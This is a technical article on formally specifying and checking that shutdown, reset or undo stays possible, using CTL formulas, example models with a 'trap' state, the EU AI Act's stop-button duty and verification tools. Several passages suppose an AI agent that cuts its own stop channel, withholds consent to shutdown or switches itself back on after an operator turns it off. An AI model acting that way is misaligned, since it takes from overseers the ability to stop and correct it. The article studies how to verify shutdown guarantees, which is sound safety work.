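# Recoverability requirements: specifying and verifying that shutdown or undo always remains possible

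## What "always remains possible" means

A system meets a recoverability requirement if, from every state it can reach, at least one continuation leads to a chosen target, such as being switched off, being reset or having its data restored. The system might be a circuit, a network protocol, an aircraft controller, or an AI agent that can change a computer's files and settings. The requirement belongs to model checking, a branch of computer science in which a program searches the states of a model to check whether a property holds. In *Principles of Model Checking* (2008), Baier and Katoen date the field to the early 1980s, when two pairs of researchers (Clarke and Emerson, Queille and Sifakis) arrived at it independently. In computation tree logic (CTL), the requirement is written AG EF target.

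Onderka and Ratschan (2024), in *Input-based Three-Valued Abstraction Refinement*, describe a small design that lacks this property. A controller with three bits of memory raises and lowers an aircraft's landing gear, and it works in ordinary use. In their example, the aircraft loses power in flight, and the controller restarts in state 000, passes through 011 and 111 to 101, and then stays in 101. The gear can extend only if the leading bit returns to 0, but no sequence of steps can reset that bit once the controller has reached 111, so the crew can never lower the gear again. The example is an illustration, but Onderka and Ratschan's tool found a real bug of this kind in a calibration program.

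Each state in that sequence is acceptable on its own, since the crew wants the gear retracted for most of a flight. The fault is that a state the crew will need later can no longer be reached, so a test that looks for forbidden states would miss it.

Switching the controller off and on again would fix the problem, but the requirement still fails because the model contains no such step from 101. Before any checking begins, somebody has to decide whether cutting the power in mid-air counts as a way out. The choice of starting conditions matters just as much. If the model let the controller start only on the ground, the fatal sequence would presumably no longer be possible and the requirement would hold. Baier and Katoen list as a general weakness of model checking that it verifies a model rather than the system itself, so the result is only as good as the model.

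### Transition systems and Model A

The usual kind of model is a transition system. It consists of a set of states, the steps allowed between them, one or more starting states, and labels recording which facts hold in each state. For a traffic light, a state is the current colour. For a running program, it is the value of every variable together with the position of the next instruction. (Baier and Katoen also attach a named action to each step, which matters when several systems communicate but not here.)

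Several steps may lead out of one state. The system takes one of them, and the model does not include which one it takes or how likely each is. A path is an infinite sequence of states in which each state follows from the one before by an allowed step. Many systems halt, but the standard definitions of CTL assume that every state has at least one step out, so a modeller gives a halted state a step to itself, which makes its path infinite.

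The reachable states are those the system can get into. *Combining model checking with simulation-based techniques for protocol verification* (2026) defines them as the smallest set that contains the starting states and every state one step on from any state in the set. The requirement applies only to these states, so a design may include a state with no way out and still pass, provided that no sequence of steps leads there from a starting state.

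Model A is a transition system for a machine with a stop channel, the line that carries stop commands. It starts in state W.

| State | Meaning | Steps lead to | Fewest steps to O |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | working, stop channel live | W, O, C | 1 |
| C | stop channel cut | C, R | 3 |
| R | under repair | W | 2 |
| O | off | O | 0 |

The labels are "working" in W, "cut" in C, "repair" in R and "off" in O. All four states are reachable because W is the start, O and C are one step from W, and R is one step from C.

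### The operators

Each CTL operator used here has two letters. The first is A for "on all paths" or E for "on some path". The second concerns time along a path: X for the next state, F for some state now or later, G for every state from now on. Tripakis (2019), in *Formal Specification*, a set of university lectures, gives the plain readings "p is possible" for EF p and "p is inevitable" for AF p. In full, for a state s and a fact p:

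- EX p holds in s if some single step from s leads to a state where p holds. In Model A, EX off holds in W and in O.
- EF p holds in s if some path from s contains a state where p holds. The state s itself counts. EF off holds in all four states of Model A.
- AF p holds in s if every path from s contains a state where p holds. AF off holds in O and nowhere else, because from each of the other states some path avoids O for ever.
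- AG p holds in s if p holds in every state on every path from s, which amounts to s and everything reachable from it. AG off, too, holds only in O.

A model satisfies a formula when all its starting states do.

EF off is true or false at each state, just as a label is, so it can be placed inside another operator, as in AG EF off. EF off holds at the states from which shutdown is possible, and AG requires it to hold at every reachable state. Könighofer (2025), in lecture slides from Graz, reads AG EF p as "from all reachable states, it is possible to reach a state that satisfies p".

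The formula is a common teaching example, usually with a restart as its target. Watt's *Hoare Logic and Model Checking* writes it as AG EF Restart, which means that from any state it is possible to reach a state where Restart holds. *Computational Tree Logic (CTL)* (Farzan, 2020) uses extracts from Baier and Katoen in which the target is the starting state, so the system can always return to where it began. In Tripakis's version, it is possible to recover from any fault.

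### What holds in Model A

The last column of the table is enough to prove that Model A satisfies AG EF off. From C, the state furthest from shutdown, the machine can go to R, then W, then O. Every state other than O has a transition to a state one step closer to O, so EF off holds in every state, and therefore AG EF off holds in W.

Yet the machine may never shut down. Model A allows a path that stays in W for ever and another that cycles through W, C and R for ever. O is at most three steps away at every point on these paths, but the machine never reaches it. Tripakis makes the same point with a two-state system, in which one state is normal and the other faulty. A recovery step leads out of the faulty state, so recovery is always possible, but the system can also stay in that state for ever. Slides from the Institute for Applied Information Processing and Communications (2023) give another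 example, in which AG EF p holds but a run that repeats the first state for ever never reaches p.

The requirement therefore guarantees that a path to shutdown exists, but not that anyone takes it. Guaranteeing the latter would require AF in place of EF, as in the formula AG(Req ⇒ AF Ack), which Watt gives alongside the restart example. This formula means that whenever a request occurs, an acknowledgement follows on every path. But replacing EF with AF in the shutdown requirement would make it too strong. AF off fails in W because the machine can keep working, which most owners want it to be able to do.

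The formula also does not specify who takes the steps. Baier and Katoen use unresolved choice in a model for the order in which parallel processes act, decisions that a designer has not yet made, and the behaviour of an unpredictable user, among other things. In their vending machine example, the customer chooses the drink, but the model represents this only as a state with two steps leading from it. In Model A, the step from W to O could likewise be an operator pressing a button. The step from C to R could be a technician noticing the dead channel, or the machine itself reporting the fault. EF treats all of these alike, so AG EF off can be true of a machine that leaves C only by its own action. A person who reads the result as "we can always switch it off" has added an assumption about who controls the repair.

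EF off also leaves out likelihood and time. It holds even if every path to shutdown depends on a step that almost never happens, and a path of three steps may take a second or a month.

### Model B and the trap

Model B replaces Model A's state C with two states, C1 and C2. The stop channel is cut in both, and both carry the label "cut". The machine can enter either from W. From C1 it can stay in C1 or go to R, as it could from C, but from C2 it can only stay in C2. C1 could represent a loose cable, and C2 damage that has also disabled the port a technician would need for the repair. The other steps are the same as in Model A: W to itself and to O, R to W, and O to itself.

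The shortest path to O still takes 1 step from W, 2 from R and 3 from C1. No path from C2 reaches O, so EF off is false there. Since C2 is reachable from W, AG EF off is false in W, and Model B violates the requirement.

A reachable state from which no path leads to the target is a trap. Traps are the only way in which the requirement can fail, and this follows from the definitions. AG p is equivalent to ¬EF ¬p: p holds in every reachable state exactly when the system can reach no state where p is false. Putting EF off in the place of p and negating both sides shows that AG EF off fails exactly when EF ¬EF off holds. And ¬EF off, "no path reaches off", is the same as AG ¬off. The negation of the requirement is therefore

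EF AG ¬off

or, in words, some path leads to a state after which the machine is never off again. In Model B the single step from W to C2 is such a path.

A trap that the machine can reach only through a one-in-a-billion coincidence violates AG EF off just as a trap it can reach every day does, because the model contains no probabilities. There is a good case for holding a shutdown mechanism to this strict standard, because the landing-gear controller also works until an unusual event occurs. But knowing only that a system fails the check is little help in deciding how urgently to act.

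Traps are hard to find by watching a system run. A record of Model B caught in C2 reads "working, cut, cut, cut" and so on. Model A can produce the same record by staying in C when it could have gone to R. The two cases differ in a step that the machine in Model A could have taken but did not. Linear-time logics therefore cannot express the requirement, because their formulas describe one run at a time, as Gordon explains in lectures at Cambridge. Testing the repair procedure can also miss a trap, since a technician may restore the machine from C1 a thousand times without learning anything about C2.

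### Simulation

Engineers usually check a simplified model rather than the full system, then argue that the two correspond. The oldest precise notion of this correspondence is simulation. Robin Milner developed it at Swansea in two handwritten memos from 1970 and 1971, which were recovered from an Oxford archive for the blog post *where simulation came from* (2025). Milner had noticed that programmers often store data in an unnatural form for speed while still thinking in terms of the natural one. In his account, the real program simulates an ideal program that nobody wrote. *An Algebraic Definition of Simulation Between Programs* (Milner, 1971) is the published version and combines the two memos.

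For transition systems the definition is as follows. System M simulates system N if somebody can draw up a list of pairs, each with a state of N first and a state of M second, that meets three conditions:

1. Every starting state of N appears in a pair with a starting state of M.
2. The two states in a pair have the same labels.
3. If (s, t) is a pair and N has a step from s to s′, then M has a step from t to some t′ such that (s′, t′) is also a pair.

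M can therefore keep matching every step that N takes. Milner's proof method was to list the pairs of states and check them one at a time. Each check covers only the steps out of the two states in a pair, so the proof doesn't require reasoning about whole runs.

Model A simulates Model B through the pairs (W, W), (C1, C), (C2, C), (R, R) and (O, O). All are straightforward except the two involving the cut channel. From C1, the machine in Model B can stay or move to R, and Model A allows both from C. From C2, it can only stay, which Model A also allows from C.

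Model B also simulates Model A, with the pairs (W, W), (C, C1), (R, R) and (O, O). C1 matches everything C can do, and C2 appears in no pair.

Each model can therefore match the other step for step, yet AG EF off is true of Model A and false of Model B. The pair (C2, C) in the first list accounts for the difference. C can match C2's only step, but C2 cannot match the step from C to R, which leads to repair and so to shutdown. The third condition does not require C2 to match that step.

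## Writing the requirement: shutdown, reset and undo

AG EF off is true of Model A and false of Model B, but "off" may not be the most important state to keep reachable. A backup server that has lost every file can still shut down. The owner of such a machine may care more about returning it to its initial state, or about restoring one particular thing it changed.

### Three targets

- Shutdown: AG EF off.
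- Reset: AG EF initial, where the label "initial" is true only in the starting state.
- Undo: for each value v of a chosen variable x, AG(x=v → AG EF x=v).

The variable in the undo formula might be the contents of a file or a permission setting. AG appears twice because the guarantee begins only once x has had the value v. From then on, however the system continues, some path must lead to a state where x is v again. (Planning theory asks instead whether an agent can undo a single action.)

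In Model A, let x be the condition of the stop channel, which is live in W and O and cut in C and R. The undo formula holds for the value "live", because the machine can go from C through R to W. It fails for the value "cut", because a machine that has been in C and then reaches O can never return to a state where the channel is cut. There is no reason to restore a cut channel, so the requirement should cover only the values worth restoring. In Model B the formula also fails for "live", because the machine cannot leave C2.

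A file can have too many possible contents for anyone to write a formula for each. A modeller can instead add a variable called "saved", which takes an arbitrary value at the start and never changes, and check the single formula AG(x=saved → AG EF x=saved). The formula must hold in every starting state, so this one check covers every value. The added variable makes the model larger, because each state needs a separate copy for every value of "saved".

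The undo formula can also be true when nobody could restore the old version in practice. If the model lets a user type anything into a file, every earlier version is always reachable, because the user might happen to type it. The EF formula therefore holds even when an agent has deleted the only copy and nobody remembers what was in it. The modeller should leave such chance edits out of the model, or add a requirement that a stored copy of the old value still exists.

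Being able to restore each of two variables does not guarantee being able to restore both together. Suppose an agent has deleted two files and then permanently filled most of the disk, leaving room to restore either file from a backup but not both. An operator can always restore either file, removing the other if necessary, so both undo formulas hold even though the operator can never have both files again at the same time.

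### How the targets constrain one another

The reset requirement, AG EF initial, is much stronger than it looks, because a machine with a single starting state that satisfies it can get from any reachable state to any other. Take any two reachable states, s and t, and call the starting state i. The requirement guarantees a path from s back to i, and since t is reachable, there is also a path from i to t. Joining them gives a path from s to t.

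Reset therefore includes undo for every variable and combination of variables, since the machine can return to the whole state in which they had their old values. But requiring reset rules out permanent changes that people want. If an operator permanently revokes an agent's access to a bank account, no path leads back to the initial state in which the agent had access, so AG EF initial fails.

The proof depends on having only one starting state. If there are several, they are all labeled "initial", and the machine may be able to return to one of them but not to the one it started from.

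The shutdown requirement, AG EF off, and the reset requirement, AG EF initial, can also be incompatible. Suppose the machine does not start in an off state and, once off, stays off. If AG EF off holds, the machine can reach an off state from the start. It cannot return to the start from there, so EF initial is false in that reachable off state, and AG EF initial is therefore false.

Model A is an example of this, with W as the initial state. Adding a restart step from O to W makes both formulas true, but then somebody has to decide who may take it. If the machine can take it alone, it can switch itself back on after the operator switches it off, and AG EF off will still be true.

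### Why exact reset usually fails

In most real systems, exact reset fails for the more mundane reason that part of the state can never return to its initial value. For example, if the state includes a counter that goes up by one at every step, the counter is 0 only in the initial state, so AG EF initial is false no matter what else the machine can restore. An append-only log has the same effect from its first entry. An operator supervising an agent presumably wants such a log, and shouldn't give it up to make the formula true.

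A counter with a fixed number of digits can be worse, because it eventually wraps round to 0. The formula may then be true only because the machine can wait for the counter to wrap.

The remedy is to name only the variables that matter, as in AG EF (settings=default ∧ data=original). Onderka and Ratschan did this for the calibration program in which their tool found a bug. Their target specifies only that the program is at the start of its main loop and that its output registers hold the intended values.

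Another way to loosen the target is to accept any state equivalent to the initial one, meaning that the system can do exactly the same things from either state. If nothing in the system reads the log, and the log's contents are not among the labels, a longer log does not affect equivalence. Timing can still make the definition too strict. *A model of actors and grey failures* (2022) rejects an earlier definition that required every state the system could be in at time n to be equivalent to the initial one. Several actions may happen within one unit of time, and the system need not return to an equivalent state after each of them. The replacement requires only that each path through that unit of time contain at least one equivalent state. This is still stronger than EF in one respect, since it covers every path.

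A reset requirement can also let the system return to states other than the starting one. *QCTL model-checking with QBF solvers* (2020) defines a "reset property" that holds if there is a set of at most m states such that, from every reachable state, the system can reach at least one of them. The check searches for these states, so nobody has to name them in advance. The paper tests this on a system whose starting state leads into n separate cycles. The system can't leave a cycle once it has entered it, so the set must include a state from each cycle, and the property holds exactly when m is at least n.

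Model A has the property with m = 1, since O is reachable from everywhere. Model B needs m = 2, with the states O and C2, but C2 is the trap. The search finds a set of states of which the system can always reach at least one. This is useful to know about an unfamiliar design, but a person still has to judge whether those states are acceptable targets.

### Step limits

EF off allows a path of any length. *Resilience of Well-structured Graph Transformation Systems* (2021) sets a limit instead: from every reachable state where a condition BAD holds, some path of at most k steps must lead to a state where SAFE holds. In CTL this takes one EX for each step. With off as the safe condition, BAD true everywhere and a limit of 2, the formula is

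AG(off ∨ EX off ∨ EX EX off)

Model A violates it because the machine gets no further than W in two steps from C. Model A satisfies it if the limit is 3, which adds EX EX EX off to the list.

The limit of 3 was bound to hold, because a shortest path never visits the same state twice and so has at most three steps in a model with four states. Any finite model that satisfies AG EF off also satisfies it with some limit, so it is more useful to check whether the operator can accept that limit. A single limit for the whole machine may be too crude. The condition BAD allows different limits for different situations, such as one step when the machine is working and three when the channel is cut, both of which Model A meets.

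A step limit is not a deadline, since the machine in Model A can stay in C indefinitely with shutdown three steps away.

### Harmless routes

Some machines are dangerous to stop abruptly. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, contrasts an escalator, which anyone present can stop with a red button, with a process plant, which must be shut down in sequence. Even on the escalator, an unwarranted stop can injure riders. Requiring only that such machines can always be shut down isn't enough, because the way they stop may itself do harm.

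The CTL operator U, for "until", can express this. E[safe U off] holds in a state if some path from that state reaches off and every earlier state on the path is safe. The requirement is then AG E[safe U off]. This formula doesn't require the off state itself to be safe, so a designer who needs it to be should write AG E[safe U (off ∧ safe)].

Suppose that in Model A "safe" is false only in R, because the repair exposes live wiring. Every path from C to O goes through R, so E[safe U off] is false in C and the requirement fails. AG EF off still holds, but from C the machine can be turned off only if a technician takes a risk.

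Suppose that "safe" is false only in C. The requirement fails again, because the path includes its starting state. AG E[safe U off] therefore also forbids the machine from ever being in an unsafe state unless it is off, which may be more than the designer meant. A weaker version, AG(safe → E[safe U off]), requires a safe route to off only from safe states. Model A satisfies this version when only C is unsafe. Because the weaker version places no condition on unsafe states, designers should use it in addition to AG EF off.

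### Possible for whom?

Suppose the step from W to O in Model A happens only if the agent running the machine consents. AG EF off is true even if the agent never consents, because the step stays in the model. The formula would fail only if the modeller removed the steps that this agent never takes.

*Formal Verification of Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems for Ballistic Rocket Flight* (2025) observes that, for systems with autonomous agents, people usually want to know who can direct the system. *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* (Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman, 2002) calls a result a "collaborative possibility" if all the parties together can bring it about, which is what EF expresses. It calls a result an "adversarial possibility" if one party can bring it about whatever the others do. The stronger shutdown requirement is AG ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩F off, meaning that in every reachable state the operator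 has a strategy that leads to off whatever the agent does. Model A fails this requirement if the machine alone decides when to leave C.

AG EF off is reasonable to check when the concern is that equipment might break in a way nobody can repair, since everyone involved can be expected to help. The other requirement is better suited to an agent that might resist, because a path to shutdown that needs the agent's help then gives little assurance.

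### Formulas that are easy to write by mistake

Several formulas are similar enough to AG EF off that a designer could write one of them instead. The table shows whether each formula holds in each of the two models, with "request" true only in W.

| Formula | Meaning | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG EF off | shutdown always remains possible | true | false |
| EF off | shutdown is possible from the start | true | true |
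| AG AF off | from every reachable state, shutdown is inevitable | false | false |
| AG(request → AF off) | after every request, shutdown is inevitable | false | false |

Only AG EF off separates the machine with a trap from the machine without one.

EF off is too weak a requirement. It holds in Model B because the machine can go straight from W to O, and it would still hold however many traps the model had elsewhere. An engineer who starts a system and then turns it off has shown only that EF off holds.

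AG AF off is too strong for most purposes. According to Tripakis's comparison of the logics, AG AF p means that p holds infinitely often on every path. If off is final, the formula requires every run to end in shutdown, which Model A does not guarantee. If the machine can restart, the formula requires it to shut down again and again, which would be right for a server that must reboot regularly.

AG(request → AF off) is a sensible requirement, but it concerns whether the machine obeys a shutdown request, whereas AG EF off concerns whether steps leading to shutdown remain available. Both models fail AG(request → AF off) because a machine in W can ignore the request and keep working. The formula can also hold when shutdown is impossible from some states. Add to Model B a state Q, in which a request has arrived, with a step from W to Q and a single step out of Q, to O. If "request" is true only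 in Q, every request leads to shutdown and the formula holds. The trap at C2 is still there, but no request ever arrives in it. A machine could thus satisfy the formula by cutting its stop channel, since it would then receive no requests. Neither requirement implies the other, so a designer who wants both has to check both.

### Translating the "stop button" in the EU AI Act

Laws on shutdown involve the same choices. Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers human oversight of AI systems that the Act defines as "high-risk". According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, which has the text as consolidated on 27 July 2026, the people overseeing such a system must be able to intervene in its operation or interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that allows it "to come to a halt in a safe state".

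This duty does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, sets the start date at 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for systems classified as high-risk under Annex I, which covers AI in already regulated products. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same dates. Systems already on the market by then fall under the rules only if their designs later change significantly. However, systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their designs do not change.

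To translate the text, begin with the target. A halt in a safe state is halted ∧ safe, which is narrower than "off". Article 14 requires effective oversight while a system is in use, so the requirement covers the states with that label. The simplest version is

AG(in use → EF(halted ∧ safe))

This is probably too weak. The article gives the power to interrupt to the human overseers, and a path that depends on the system's consent gives them no such power. Recital 73 of the Act, which Perez quotes, points the same way, since it refers to built-in constraints that "cannot be overridden by the system itself". A better translation is

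AG(in use → ⟨⟨overseer⟩⟩F(halted ∧ safe))

The formula AG(pressed → AF(halted ∧ safe)), which the mention of a button might suggest instead, would be true even of a system whose overseers could never press the button. The legislators can hardly have intended to allow such a system.

If an overseer can force a safe halt, then a safe halt is reachable, so any system that satisfies the stronger formula also satisfies the EF version. An ordinary CTL model checker can therefore show that a design falls short of Article 14 on this reading, but not that it complies. Even a failure might not settle the legal question, because the article requires these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate", which no formula captures.

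The translation also exposes gaps in the article. Perez notes that legal stop requirements rarely specify, among other things, who may stop the system, when they may do so or what counts as a safe state. A modeller has to define a safe state, because the check needs a label that is true or false in every state. A system that halts safely and restarts itself a moment later would still satisfy the formula. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments and found that only seven contain binding requirements on stopping, and that none fully specifies when operation may resume.

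Article 14 addresses undo less directly. According to the European Commission page, overseers must be able to "disregard, override or reverse the output" of a system. If the system only recommends a decision, reversing the output may well restore the earlier position. But if an agent has already sent a payment or deleted a database, its output has had effects that the wording does not clearly cover. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) cautions that rollback works only if there are clearly defined safe states to return to, which again requires naming a target. For agents that take irreversible actions, *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) recommends undo "where technically feasible" and confirmation prompts before high-impact actions. A confirmation prompt lets a person refuse a step that would put the old value out of reach, but it does not make the undo formula true.

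## Which logics and tools can express the requirement

Many verification tools cannot accept AG EF off because the formula combines a claim about all paths with a claim about some path. To check it, an engineer needs to know which tools accept it and what the others can do instead.

### Universal and existential formulas

We classify a CTL formula by its path quantifiers after moving every negation inward until it stands directly in front of a label. For example, ¬EF off becomes AG ¬off. The resulting formula belongs to the universal fragment (ACTL) if its only path quantifier is A, and to the existential fragment (ECTL) if its only path quantifier is E. AG ¬off is universal and EF off is existential. AG EF off contains both quantifiers, so as written it belongs to neither fragment, but some other formula with the same meaning might.

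If a universal formula holds in a model, it still holds after an engineer deletes steps, as long as each state keeps at least one, because every path of the smaller model was already a path of the larger one. An existential formula still holds after steps are added, because new steps do not destroy existing paths. For nested operators, the same argument works from the innermost operator outwards.

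If M simulates N, then every universal formula true in M is true in N, and every existential formula true in N is true in M. Piribauer and Zschuppe (2026), in *The Modal Logic of Abstraction Refinement*, note that only universal formulas carry over in general from a simplified model to the system it represents. AG EF is not universal, so verifying it on a simplified model does not, in general, establish it for the system.

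### Two changes to Model A

No universal formula is equivalent to the requirement AG EF off. An equivalent formula would be true in Model A, and it would stay true if the step from C to R were deleted, because deleting a step can't make a true universal formula false. But after the deletion, C's only remaining step leads back to C, so off can't be reached from C and AG EF off is false.

No existential formula is equivalent to AG EF off either. An existential formula that is true in a model stays true when states and steps are added. AG EF off is true in Model A, but suppose we add a state D that is not labelled "off" and has a step only to itself, and a step from W to D. AG EF off is then false, because no "off" state can be reached from D.

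The deletion argument also rules out linear temporal logic (LTL), which many tools use. LTL formulas contain operators such as F and G without A or E, and a model satisfies a formula when every path does. Deleting steps only removes paths, so an LTL formula that was true stays true. Gordon gives this proof for a model with only two states. *Skeleton Abstraction for Universal Temporal Properties* (2021) reaches the same classification from the grammar, placing LTL inside the universal fragment of CTL*, a larger logic that contains both LTL and CTL.

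Models A and B simulate each other, so every universal formula and every existential formula has the same truth value in both. The same holds for any combination of these formulas using "and", "or" and "not", but AG EF off is true in one model and false in the other. An engineer could therefore run any number of LTL checks and simple reachability checks on a model's labels and still not know whether it contains a trap.

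Bisimulation does preserve the requirement. It requires each state of a pair to be able to match the other's steps, and C2 cannot match C's. *Emergency kit for CTL* (Laroussinie, 2025) proves that if every state has finitely many successors, two models satisfy the same CTL formulas exactly when they are bisimilar.

### Refuting the requirement is no easier in kind

The negation, EF AG ¬off, is also mixed. Negating a universal formula gives an existential one, and vice versa, so if EF AG ¬off were equivalent to either kind, AG EF off would be equivalent to the other. The addition argument rules out an existential equivalent for AG EF off, and the deletion argument rules out a universal one. In Model B, where the negation is true, an engineer can make it false either by deleting the step from W to C2 or by adding a step from C2 to R.

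To refute an ordinary invariant, such as "the temperature never exceeds 90 degrees", a tool needs only one path to a state where it is false. To refute AG EF off, the tool must show both the path from W to C2 and that no path from C2 reaches O, which is a claim about every path from C2. A report of a trap should therefore include both parts, and a reviewer should be suspicious of one that contains only a path.

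### What existing tools accept

The simplest choice is a tool that reads CTL, such as nuXmv, which Tripakis shows and which accepts CTL and LTL specifications in the same file. Such a tool is sufficient if the model is finite and small enough for it to handle.

TLA+, a specification language, is less convenient. The consultant Hillel Wayne writes in *Proving What's Possible* (Computer Things, 2026) that neither TLA+ nor Alloy, another modelling language, has built-in support for claims that something is possible.

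TLA+ users can check the simpler formula EF off indirectly. When Maurer (2021), in *CTL Property to Temporal Property*, asked how to translate a formula containing EF, Willy Schultz suggested giving the model checker the opposite claim. For shutdown, the engineer asks it to verify that the machine is never off, and any counterexample is a path to off. Wayne points out that this method is flawed when a model has several starting states, because the tool stops at a counterexample from one of them and off may be unreachable from the others.

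The trick does not extend to AG EF off, which requires a path to off from every reachable state. Helwer (2024) proposed checking whether at least one run has a property in *Existential quantifiers over behaviors for temporal properties*, and Wayne gave a shutdown state that the system can always reach as an example of something the trick cannot express. An engineer could repeat the trick from each reachable state in turn, which would take four checks for Model A but is impractical for a model with millions of states. A better option is to export the states and steps as a graph and search it with a separate program. *Breaking the limits of TLA+ model checking* recommends working on the graph for other properties that the TLA+ checker cannot easily handle.

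### Lamport's workaround

The classic way to prove the requirement with linear-time tools comes from Lamport (1998), in *Proving Possibility Properties*. The engineer invents an extra rule for the system and proves two things about it:

1. Every run that obeys the rule reaches the target infinitely often.
2. Every finite run of the original system can continue in a way that obeys the rule.

So from any state it reaches, the system can start following the rule and will then reach the target. The rule only shows that a path exists, so the system doesn't have to follow it in practice.

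Lamport's example has two whole numbers, x and y, which both start at 0. Each step raises or lowers x by 1 or, if x is 0, raises or lowers y by 1. To prove that y can always become 17, Lamport adds the rule that from some moment on x moves only towards 0 and y only towards 17, and that the system keeps taking such steps while it can. Because the rule applies only from some moment on, it allows any finite run beforehand and so meets the second condition. For Model A, the rule could be that from some moment on the machine always goes from C to R, from R to W and from W to O.

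The first condition is an ordinary linear-time claim. The second follows automatically if the engineer builds the rule only from the system's own steps, in a form Lamport specifies. Lamport also proves that a suitable rule exists whenever the requirement holds, given a language expressive enough to state it. The engineer still has to find the rule, and failing to find one does not show that there is a trap.

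This is consistent with the deletion argument because the rule changes with the system. No single LTL formula expresses the requirement for every model. In *A Science of Concurrent Programs*, Lamport (2025) writes the requirement directly, using a formula that refers to the program's own steps, but he notes that checking such formulas would require different tools.

Lamport doubts that possibility properties matter for real systems. In *Proving Possibility Properties*, Lamport argues that a cash machine customer wants money to come out after pressing the right buttons, and that the mere possibility of a withdrawal isn't enough, since a meteorite could make that happen too. On this view, possibility claims are useful mainly for testing a model, which is wrong if it never lets the customer press a button.

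This argument is convincing for the cash machine, which does not control whether a customer can reach its buttons. It is less convincing for a machine that can disable its own stop channel, because whether anyone can still stop it then depends on the machine. Lamport is right that passing the check guarantees little, but failing it is more informative, because if an accurate model contains a trap, the machine can reach a state from which nobody can ever turn it off.

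### Why logs cannot settle it

Many operators would rather watch the running system than build a model of it. A runtime monitor is a program that watches the system automatically. *Adventures in Monitorability* (Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues, 2019) describes monitors that follow the current execution and give verdicts that cannot be changed later.

Model A and Model B can produce exactly the same logs of labels, including "working, cut, cut, cut". Any verdict on AG EF off that a monitor reaches from such a log will therefore be wrong for one of the two models. This is true even of a log that ends in "off", because the machine in Model B can also shut down before it enters C2.

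Even a complete collection of logs would not distinguish the two models, because both have the same set of possible logs. Laroussinie makes this point with a smaller pair of models. But Tripakis remarks that someone with every run of a system could in principle reconstruct its branching. Both can be right, because what a complete collection shows depends on what each log entry records. It would show that R sometimes follows C1 and never follows C2 if each entry identified the exact state, but not if entries recorded only the label "cut".

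In practice, nobody has a complete collection. A monitor that recognises C2 can still raise a useful alarm when the machine enters it, but someone must first have used a model to find that C2 is a trap.

### Fair runs and random runs

A finite model satisfies AG EF off exactly when every strongly fair run visits an off state infinitely often. A run is strongly fair if, whenever a step is available infinitely often, the run takes that step infinitely often.

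The proof follows one in *Progress, Justness and Fairness* (van Glabbeek and Höfner, 2018). Suppose the requirement holds, and take any strongly fair run. The model is finite, so the run visits some state infinitely often. If that state is n steps from off, it has a step to a state n − 1 steps from off. That step is available infinitely often, so the run takes it infinitely often, and repeating the argument n times brings the run to off. Conversely, if the requirement fails, a finite run can enter a trap and continue fairly from there without ever being off again.

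Van Glabbeek and Höfner state their result for reaching the target once. For AG EF off, "once" has to be replaced with "infinitely often", because a machine might shut down, restart and only then enter a state from which it can never shut down again.

In Model A, strong fairness excludes the two kinds of run that never shut down. One kind stays in C forever without taking the step to R, which is always available. The other keeps returning to W without taking the step to O.

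Randomness can take the place of fairness. If the next step is chosen at random, with a fixed positive probability for every step out of the current state, then a finite model satisfies AG EF off exactly when a random run is off infinitely often with probability 1. This holds for any choice of positive probabilities. *Interactive verification of Markov chains* (2012) links the fairness and probability versions by proving that almost every random run is fair in this sense.

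If all the available steps in each state of Model A are equally likely, the machine goes from C through R and W to O in three steps with probability 1/2 × 1 × 1/3 = 1/6. It is more likely to reach O within three steps from W or R. The probability that it is not off after 3k steps is therefore at most (5/6)^k, which is below 3% after 60 steps and tends to zero. In Model B, with equally likely steps, the machine ends in O or C2, each with probability 1/2.

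LTL tools can use the fairness version to check the requirement on a finite model. The engineer assumes strong fairness for every individual step and checks GF off, which means "off holds infinitely often". The model must give each step its own name, because labels like "cut" are too coarse.

### Where the restatement fails

The restatement can fail in an infinite model. One example is a counter that goes up by one with probability 0.6 and down by one with probability 0.4, except at 0, where it always goes up. If the target is 0, AG EF target holds because the counter can always return to 0 by going down enough times.

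Let h be the probability that the counter ever reaches 0 from 1. It may go straight down, with probability 0.4. Otherwise it goes up to 2, with probability 0.6, and must then come down a level twice, each time with probability h. Hence

h = 0.4 + 0.6h²

The solutions are 1 and 2/3, and the smaller one is correct because the counter drifts upwards and may never return to zero. From 10, the probability of reaching zero is (2/3)^10, which is less than 2%. If the counter were a backlog of faults that technicians had to clear before shutdown, shutdown would always be possible but would become less likely as the backlog grew.

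Strong fairness doesn't help here. A run that climbs for ever visits each number only finitely often, so no step is available infinitely often and the run counts as fair. *Decisive Markov Chains* (Abdulla, Ben Henda and Mayr, 2007) identifies infinite models in which the probability version still holds. It is sufficient that, for some fixed α > 0, the probability of reaching the target from each state is either zero or at least α. The counter has no such α, because (2/3)^n approaches zero as n grows.

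When a system has continuous quantities such as position or temperature, a random run usually has probability zero of hitting any exact value. *Topological Fairness in Continuous-State Systems* (2026) therefore defines fairness for regions of the state space instead of single states.

Even in a finite model, an agent that chooses its own steps need not behave like a fair coin. In van Glabbeek and Höfner's example, Bob keeps telephoning Alice. The usual fairness assumptions each imply that she will eventually answer, but she may not want to talk to him. Likewise, an agent in C may choose to stay there every time, and a trained policy that never takes the step to R has the same effect as deleting that step. The fairness check on Model A would still succeed because the fairness assumption excludes such agents.

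## Checking and repairing a finite model

For a finite model, an engineer can check AG EF off without assuming anything about fairness or probability. The check takes two searches of the state graph.

### Two searches

The first search starts with the states labelled "off" and works backwards, adding every state that has a step into the set collected so far, until there is nothing left to add. EF off holds in exactly the states in this set. The second search runs forwards from the starting states and collects every reachable state. Any reachable state missing from the backward set is a trap, and if there are none, the requirement holds.

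| Round of the backward search | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Start | O | O |
| 1 | O, W | O, W |
| 2 | O, W, R | O, W, R |
| 3 | O, W, R, C | O, W, R, C1 |
| 4 | nothing to add | nothing to add |

The forward search reaches every state in both models. Model A therefore passes. In Model B, the backward search never adds C2 because its only step leads back to itself, so C2 is a trap.

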